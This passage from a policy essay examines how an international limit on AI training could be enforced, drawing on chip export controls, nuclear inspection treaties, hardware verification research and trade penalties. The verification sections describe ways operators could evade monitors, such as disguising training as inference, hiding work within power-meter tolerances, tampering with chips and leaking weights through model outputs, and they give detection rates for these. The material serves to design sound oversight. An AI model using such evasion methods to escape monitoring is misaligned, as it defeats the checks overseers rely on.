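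The Declaration reaffirms the importance of cooperating on the enforcement of "our respective policies", which leaves each government free to decide what its policy is. This is weaker than the commitment to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer that Business Today reports. The Declaration contains no list of controlled goods, no promise to refuse a particular buyer and no duty to consult before filling an order that another member has refused. Even the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which makes no such promise about buyers, has a control list and a duty to consult. The Declaration also does not provide for inspections or penalties, or limit anyone's AI. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama among the plans whose financing and monitoring remain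 unsettled.

The membership doesn't match the supply chain either. The United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, which hold the two tightest chokepoints, did not. NDTV reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, but Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December. Several signatories matter more as buyers or hosts of data centres than as suppliers. The day after Singapore signed, the United States named it among five countries with a high risk of diverting chips to forbidden users.

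### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies that cannot legally import advanced chips have had three other ways to get the computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). They could have chips diverted through a third country, rent them in someone else's data centre, or design their own and have a foreign factory make them.

Nobody can say with much confidence how many chips have been smuggled. The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for worldwide may include smuggled ones, but they also include chips that nobody has hidden. The number smuggled could also be higher than one million, because records may list a smuggled chip as the property of a legitimate data centre. US authorities suspect something similar at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers.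 Head Topics reports allegations that Megaspeed imported huge numbers of Nvidia chips and may have used data-centre purchases as cover for smuggling some into China.

Renting was easier than smuggling because it appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. After the US tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips. US officials worried that some Chinese firms may also have acquired banned Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. But data centres that had already received chips without a licence could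 keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more computing power than 758 H100s provide. This threshold equals 12 million points on the scale used in the EU's chip list. The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre does not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the access. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies headquartered in the US, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use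 foreign chip factories.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS appears to be claiming power over services that foreign companies provide, after supporting a bill that would have given it that power. The text of the rule also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported.

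Divisions within the US government have weakened enforcement. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite unnamed sources who say Trump approved action against chip diversion three times in 2026 while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it. The government then put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its export blacklist. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports that the analyst Chris McGuire said the listing had "ZERO effect" because it left out a key provision.

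If enacted, the same defence package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Nvidia has already stopped selling H200s to China, though it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Whether refusal builds up a rival

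China has criticised the November rule as economic coercion and said it would take the measures necessary to protect its interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. China has its own chokepoint, rare earths, which the United States and Japan want it to export more freely. In the longer run, its best response is to make the chips itself.

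ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed this up. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk an unproven Chinese machine. If ASML is barred from selling, Chinese toolmakers gain guaranteed customers, who provide the income and practice they need to improve. The Dutch parliament has similarly warned the US Congress that it risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

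Supporters of the controls reply that selling the machines helps China more than refusing to sell them does. They argue that China was subsidising its own chip industry long before 2022 and that continued sales by ASML won't make it stop, while every imported machine adds to China's chip output. IO+ reports that China has more than 300 DUV machines, and that machines of this kind make Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

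The reply is stronger for machines than for finished chips. Imported machines help Huawei make chips, while imported Nvidia chips compete with Huawei's own. Withholding machines therefore hinders Chinese chip production, though it also encourages Chinese toolmakers, whereas withholding chips gives Huawei a protected market at home. This favours selling some chips but not the machines, as the United States did when it licensed the H200. However, the chips sold to preserve the chokepoint also provide the computing power that a limit on AI is supposed to control.

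China's share of ASML's sales was 29.1 percent in 2025 by Zhang's figure, or 33 percent by IO+'s, and the company expects it to fall to about 20 percent this year. The drop could mean that Chinese factories are turning to Chinese machines or that they stockpiled Dutch ones while they could, so it doesn't show how far substitution has gone. How much substitution matters depends on how long a limit has to last. If refusals to export eroded today's chokepoints within a decade, the chokepoints could still support a pause of a year or two, but not a permanent ban.

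### What would have to change

The present controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, but an AI limit would have to depend on what a company does with its chips, whatever its nationality. A cluster of 757 H100s, just small enough to escape the November threshold, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, on the assumptions used earlier for 16 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training at that point. The same cluster would need about 42 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest ban in the proposals compared earlier. The rule might therefore help to enforce a loose limit against Chinese companies abroad, but it would be far too permissive for a strict one. It would not stop an American company from training models of any size.

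Suppliers would also have to sell chips, or at least service machines, to countries that accept monitoring, and stop if a country breaks the limit. A government that can't buy advanced chips however it behaves has nothing to lose from another refusal, so as far as chips are concerned, the L in the deterrence formula (its loss if caught) is zero.

China would then have to apply the same conditions to its own exports. It has little reason to do so while the other suppliers say they aim to hold back its chip industry, and it could reasonably ask what limits they accept themselves.

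The five governments would also have to agree on which buyers qualify. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reports that the US Commerce Secretary currently has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards and can add countries to the list of five after consulting one other official. This discretion allows a quick response to a new smuggling route, but it gives a country that has opened its data centres to inspectors much less assurance that it will keep receiving chips.

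## Mutual inspection in nuclear arms control

If suppliers sell chips only to countries that accept monitoring, rival states can monitor each other. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile bases in 1988, and Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Each state let the other's inspectors in because it wanted to send its own, and neither pair set up an authority that could overrule its members.

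### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

Each side began by declaring where it kept, made or repaired the missiles. The United States listed 31 facilities and the Soviet Union 133. Inspectors then visited sites to check the lists. In the summer of 1988, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites, while Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the sites were in allied countries such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia, so those governments had to admit inspectors too.

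After that, inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, confirmed that bases had closed, and made short-notice visits under a yearly quota. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile factories. According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the Americans had pressed for this because the Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and now made the permitted SS-25, which looked much like the SS-20 from outside.

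The United States carried out 851 inspections over 13 years, compared with 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states, which had many more sites to open. The two sides also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of observation, as The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes. Satellites mattered because inspectors went only to sites on the agreed lists. A joint commission, which met 26 times up to 2001, handled disputes and adjusted many details of the inspections, but it could make decisions only if both sides agreed.

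The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew in August 2019, also objecting that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. More inspections might not have settled the dispute, because much of it concerned how far the Russian missile could fly, and an inspector can't tell that by looking at the missile.

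### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which entered into force in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. One missile can carry several warheads, so counting missiles was no longer enough.

Twice a year each government told the other how many warheads it had deployed, in total and at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number. Between these declarations, the governments notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. By March 2021 the two countries had exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists'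 *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021).

Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at facilities that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports 35 Russian facilities open to inspection, about half as many as under the 1991 START I treaty. Inspectors could therefore visit a larger share of the facilities each year, even with fewer inspections than under START I.

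Ten missiles a year is still a small sample. If a country secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten and the inspectors choose missiles at random, each inspection has a 90 percent chance of missing the violation. All ten miss it with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance of detection within a year is about 65 percent. If the country cheats on only one missile in a hundred, the chance of detection falls to just under 10 percent.

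Sampling of this kind can deter large violations but will probably miss small ones. That was acceptable under New START because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries with more than a thousand each. A small violation of a limit on AI matters more if one hidden training run is enough to reach the forbidden result.

### Reciprocity as enforcement

Neither treaty set penalties or gave a court power over the parties. If one party broke the rules, the other could complain in the joint commission, stop meeting its own obligations in response, or leave. Under New START, a party could leave on three months' notice by stating that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it alone decided whether they had.

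Mutual inspection worked while both the United States and Russia wanted it. Each made the full 18 inspections allowed in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one a day or so later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two countries had together made 328 inspections when the pandemic halted visits in spring 2020.

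The visits never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors. Its foreign ministry said the United States wanted inspection terms that created "unilateral advantages" for itself, according to Bugos (2022), in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors given the stance of the United States and its NATO allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

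Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded in kind, first withholding its own data update and then, from June 2023, its notifications. It also withheld flight data from its missile tests, but Russia did not return to compliance. In the earlier deterrence formula, a violator's loss L under pure reciprocity cannot exceed the value it places on what the other side provides. Russia seems to have placed little value on its inspections by then. According to the State Department (2023), it had not announced plans to send a team to the United States since February 2020, although the pandemic explains part of that gap.

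Withdrawing is a stronger response to cheating, but it also frees the rival from the limit. Once the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia could deploy the disputed missile without breaking any treaty.

After inspections collapsed, Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States could still rule out a large breach using satellites and other intelligence, though a small one had become harder to detect. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Without inspections, Russia also no longer faced the risk of exposure that, the report noted, could deter false declarations.

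### Expiry and the problem of China

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Donald Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally replied. It wanted a broader agreement that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600.

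China refuses to negotiate three-way reductions because the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Its position is understandable, and so is American reluctance to accept a limit that leaves China's arsenal free to grow. A treaty between two rivals gives their inspectors no access to other countries, and its limit becomes less attractive to both as a third state catches up.

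American officials met Russian officials in Geneva in late February and planned a similar meeting with Chinese officials the next day, according to Fakti's *Reuters* (2026). But in October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that the United States and Russia had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit deal and no negotiations on a new treaty. The following month, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

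A less ambitious treaty might be easier to agree on. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) proposes a US–Russian treaty that focuses on inspections and information instead of numerical limits. Similarly, two governments that could not yet agree on an AI compute threshold might still let each other count the chips in their largest data centres. This would not limit either government, but each would know more about what it was asking the other to give up.

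Third countries would be a problem for a US–Chinese AI limit as well, since they could catch up while the two paused. Mutual inspection would not restrain them, so the United States and China would also need to control these countries' chip supplies or restrain them some other way.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, and each worried about the other's nuclear programme, as did many outsiders. In July 1991, without needing a superpower to vouch for either of them, they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

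Brazil and Argentina each report changes in their inventory of nuclear material and draw up a periodic balance, as NTI describes. The opening stock, plus what came in and minus what went out, should match the material physically present. Inspectors verify the reports and the material, and they can make a special inspection if they find a serious discrepancy. To keep the results impartial, ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil. In 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine facilities and Argentines made 60 to Brazilian ones, according to IPS.

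This system has outlasted both superpower treaties. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) reports 108 inspections, 100 inspectors and no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. ABACC says it still had 98 inspectors in 2025.

ABACC's survival is encouraging, but it is not a clean test of mutual inspection. The IAEA takes part in the inspections under a four-party agreement, so neither Argentina nor Brazil relies on its neighbour's experts alone. ABACC is also a standing agency with a secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, which makes it a more substantial institution than the superpowers' joint commissions. Neither country had a bomb to give up, and their leaders had already begun to end the rivalry in the 1980s. Neither has since wanted to leave badly enough to test the arrangement.

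Antonio Oliveira, the agency's Argentine secretary, told IPS that the model could help in the Middle East, on the Korean peninsula, or between India and Pakistan. None of these rivals has set up such an agency. They may need mutual inspection more than Argentina and Brazil did, but they also have more reason to fear what an inspector might learn.

### What made inspection tolerable

Governments accepted the inspections partly because inspectors had something definite to count. What inspectors could count also shaped the limits. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20, because bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board to count. It did not limit warheads in storage. In March 2021 the treaty counted 1,456 Russian warheads, about a third of the estimated 4,497 in Russia's stockpile. A compute threshold involves a similar compromise, because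 inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is.

It also helped that both sides were equally exposed to inspection. They had the same inspection quotas, and during the first weeks at Votkinsk they spent time making sure that inspectors there and at the American factory in Utah got matching treatment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Equal quotas may not be enough, however. Russia complained in 2022 that the conditions for inspections had come to favour the United States. An AI agreement could face the same objection if one country had far more data centres to open, or if sanctions made it harder for one side's inspectors to travel.

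The inspected side also had to be able to protect its secrets. A cover over a warhead hides its design but still lets inspectors count it, which is all the treaty requires. Secrets are harder to protect in a data centre. Inspectors could count the chips without learning much about the models, but to enforce a limit on training they also need to know what the chips are computing. That may expose the code and model weights that a company or government most wants to keep from its rival, unless technical checks can confirm how the chips are being used without revealing the code or weights.

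## Checking how declared AI chips are used

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic method for checking a data centre without learning its secrets. Chips keep traces of what they have computed, and inspectors check those traces against the owner's account without reading the models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into confirming that the declared work ran and followed the rules, and confirming that the declared chips ran nothing else.

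### One verification from start to finish

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and a state declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The state gives inspectors from another state the serial number of every chip and a list of the jobs the chips ran, including idle time. For each training job, Shavit proposes that the operator keep a transcript containing the training data, the settings and copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved during training. The inspectors receive only a hash of the transcript, a short string of characters computed from it. Nobody can recover the transcript from the hash, but any change to the transcript changes the hash, so the operator can't substitute another transcript later.

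Inspectors also need a record that does not depend on the operator's honesty. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random times to copy the weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy. The timing is random because an operator who knew the schedule could load permitted weights just before each copy. Copying the weights about once every ten days is enough.

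Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording data at the building's network connection instead. Their gateway would hash the data going in and out and send the inspectors only the hashes. A splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator could check that they receive only hashes.

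The inspectors then pick random segments of the recorded work, such as the training between two saved copies of the weights. The operator supplies the data and starting weights, the hashes confirm that these are the originals, and a computer trusted by both sides repeats the computation. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes doing this in a secure neutral data centre overseen by both sides, a design taken from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

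The rerun should produce nearly the same weights as the original, though they may not match exactly because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) handles this problem for customers of commercial AI services by requiring the hashes to match exactly but allowing small differences in the numerical results.

Finally, the inspectors add up the verified work and calculate how much chip time remains unverified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. In the example, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, on the assumptions used earlier for 16 H100s. If the inspectors verify 95 percent of the month's chip time, the remaining 15,000 chip-days are enough for a forbidden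 run. If they verify 98 percent, the remaining 6,000 are too few, but two such months leave 12,000, which is enough. Inspectors therefore have to keep a running total of unverified time from month to month.

### How many reruns are enough

Rerunning samples takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger assurance, but Shavit judged them far too slow for the largest training runs.

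The calculation is the same as for the warhead counts under New START. If f is the fraction of work segments that the operator has falsified, and n the number that inspectors choose at random and rerun, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the operator falsifies 1 percent of segments, 100 reruns have a 63 percent chance of catching it, 300 have a 95 percent chance, and about 460 have a 99 percent chance. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting false records.

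These numbers do not depend on how much work the data centre does in total, but a forbidden run of a given size makes up a smaller fraction of a larger total. A run of 11,700 chip-days is 3.9 percent of the example's monthly capacity, and 76 reruns have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Among a million H100s, the same run would be 0.039 percent of monthly capacity, and a 95 percent chance of catching it would take nearly 7,700 reruns.

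The formula assumes that the declaration covers every hour of every chip, so hidden training has to replace some declared work, and that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If a rerun exposes a false segment only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many reruns. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake records of work it never did, and that ruling this out requires further tests, which researchers have not yet fully developed.

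Inspectors must also visit the chips to check their serial numbers and stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90 percent probability, within 30 days of its end. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021.

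The number of inspections is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. Shavit's guarantee also applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a chip has to store incriminating weights after the run exceeds the threshold.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. An operator that defeats one layer could still be caught by another.

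| Layer | What it catches | Main costs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | False accounts of a chip's work, and undeclared work on known chips | Possibly replacing millions of insecure chips | Commercial versions exist, but probably can't withstand a determined state |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Up to one device per chip; the strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware | Designs and components exist, but the gateway is not yet built |
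| Physical sensors, combined with reruns | False results, and chips doing more work than declared | Sensors, and a computing centre that both sides trust | Researchers have tested sensors on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that willing staff know about | Rewards and protection for staff | Usable at short notice |
| Staff interviews | Violations that inconsistent answers reveal | Inspectors' time, and some risk of leaks | Usable at short notice |
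| National intelligence | Any violation, including at hidden sites | Distrust, and findings that third countries can't easily check | Already in use |

The three layers that rely on people are ready soonest because they need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who could talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, carefully watched group, and such projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

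Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress, but they don't estimate when the layers will be ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most methods needed years of research and development, but they thought one kind of secure device could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. In April 2026, Harack still expected a robust system to take "a few years".

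Progress depends partly on funding, which has been scarce. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for this kind of hardware in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a somewhat broader field. Some of the next steps are cheap. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of their gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts.

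### Protecting both sides' secrets

A state that lets a rival install monitoring devices in its data centres risks being spied on. Inspectors may also need to keep their tests secret, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and an operator that sees the tests in advance can train the model to pass them.

The neutral data centre addresses this by dividing control. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side supervises their use and controls what leaves the building. The two governments can agree to release only whether the work passed or failed. They would also have to prevent the monitoring devices in ordinary data centres from being used for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the designs simple and publishing them, physically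 scanning the devices for hidden additions, and not connecting them to the internet.

Secure enclaves offer similar protection electronically. An enclave is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each participant checks for itself that the enclave is running exactly the agreed software before releasing any data. The protection depends on that software, because an unexamined program could copy the secrets out.

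The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tried this approach. They inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks the technique is good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to keep out the United States or China, so an agreement between those two countries would need something stronger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says enclaves on AI chips are better suited to checking work on a single chip than to certifying a full training run on thousands.

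### Tampering

The operator has the chips in its building all year, while inspectors see a few of them briefly. Shavit accepts that an attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. But most such attacks leave physical damage that a later inspection would find, especially if the chips have packaging that shows whether it has been opened. An operator that tampered with every chip in a large training run would risk discovery whenever inspectors checked one at random.

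Baker and colleagues have less confidence in features built into AI chips than in separate devices. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to prioritize speed over security, and they can't fix most hardware flaws after manufacture. Separate devices are easier to secure because they have no other function, and both sides can take apart a random sample of them.

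The gateway takes this further by having each side observe the other's components, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. But it works only if data has no other way out of the building. It would also make the results of a hidden training run hard to get out, but wouldn't directly stop the run. The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a very large data centre could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They report progress on making AI computations exactly repeatable, which would help close this gap.

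### Telling training from ordinary use

The same chips can train a model or run it to answer users' questions (inference). Inspectors who can rerun the work can tell directly which of these the chips were doing. Without that access, they have to work it out from outside. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this to be difficult against a well-resourced state if inspectors had only power consumption to go on.

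Tests in 2026 were more encouraging. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

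They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but an extra test raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so even an undetected cheat would need more chips or more time.

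Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also tested one H200, but the software learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The method needs a clean recording of the declared work for comparison. If the recording is incomplete or the operator corrupts it, the monitor may miss hidden training without showing any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know to be training, but this does not expose every such failure.

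At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would also have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would probably cause. But neither study tested a cluster, and Kimpson used a small model and an operator that did not adapt its methods to the detector.

Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type, because the energy needed for each operation depends on how the operator runs the chip. In an invented example, an operator declares 100 units of computation, each needing between 1.0 and 1.2 joules. Inspectors must accept any reading up to 120 joules as consistent with the declaration. If the operator does the declared work with 100 joules, it can use another 20 for hidden work. If that work needs 0.8 joules a unit, the operator can do 25 units undetected.

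In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the real ranges on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. They also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity.

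Rerunning the declared work under the observed operating conditions, together with other restrictions on the operator, reduced the bound to 5.9 percent at best. If H100s behaved the same way, that would equal 590 of the example's 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Power meters alone therefore can't enforce a strict limit, though they could help enforce a looser one.

### Older chips

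Many of the chips already in use lack the security features that Shavit's design requires. Shavit warned in 2023 that some could not be upgraded or even found, so the system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. Replacing the chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, at $120 billion.

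Existing chips will matter less as they age, but a limit that starts soon would have to cover them. Network taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres, though fitting one to every chip would mean making and installing millions. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in.

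Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with one another, but their link to the outside would be fast enough to send text to users and too slow for efficient training with other groups. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. However, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about three months. Under a strict limit, the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to monitor what each one computes.

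### Chips that enforce the limit themselves

Some devices could stop forbidden work as well as report it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system that places a secure processor alongside the AI chip in a protective enclosure. The processor could check the AI chip's work against the declaration or control which other chips it connects to. The enclosure could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both built-in and retrofitted versions of the system.

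A chip of this kind could block forbidden work, or slow down unless it regularly received a new licence. The restriction would apply even in data centres that inspectors had not found. But whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI, and few governments would give a rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the inspected state could issue its own licences while inspectors watched, so the inspectors would know which chips were running but could not turn them off.

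If inspectors cannot shut down the chips, governments have to decide what to do about a suspicious result. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely. If doubts remained, it could demand that the data centre temporarily stop work, or impose partial penalties. If an operator refused to cooperate, inspectors would have grounds to presume a violation.

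## Trade penalties for countries that stay out

Once inspectors find a violation, other governments need a way to penalize the violator. Under New START, each side could withhold only its own compliance, and Russia came to place little value on American compliance. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this an internal penalty because it comes from the agreement itself. An external penalty comes from some other relationship, as when members of a treaty to protect whales put a duty on an uncooperative country's exports. An external penalty can cost a country much more than the agreement is worth to it, and it can also apply to countries that never joined.

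### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty to use trade this way is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which damage the ozone layer that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. A country that stayed out would benefit from the ozone layer that others paid to protect, and its factories could take over the business that members gave up. Economists call this shift of production "leakage".

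Article 4 of the treaty targets the second gain. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP's) *Article 4*. The article also provides for a ban on importing products that contain CFCs and discourages parties from exporting the technology to make the chemicals. But a country can avoid these restrictions without joining if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully observes the treaty's limits and has submitted data to prove it. The parties considered this exemption for Colombia, according to UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*.

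Poorer countries got more time to comply. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that they had easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point as rich countries. From 1990, rich countries paid poorer countries' compliance costs through the Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. India had planned to expand its CFC production and resisted joining at first, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

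*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries took part in the 1987 negotiations. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, the first 46 countries to ratify included all the major producers, and membership became universal in 2009.

### Why the ban tipped countries into joining

Barrett, an economist, argues that the threat of the trade ban was enough and that members never had to impose it. The ban does more economic harm to outsiders as more countries join, so once enough have joined, the rest are better off joining too.

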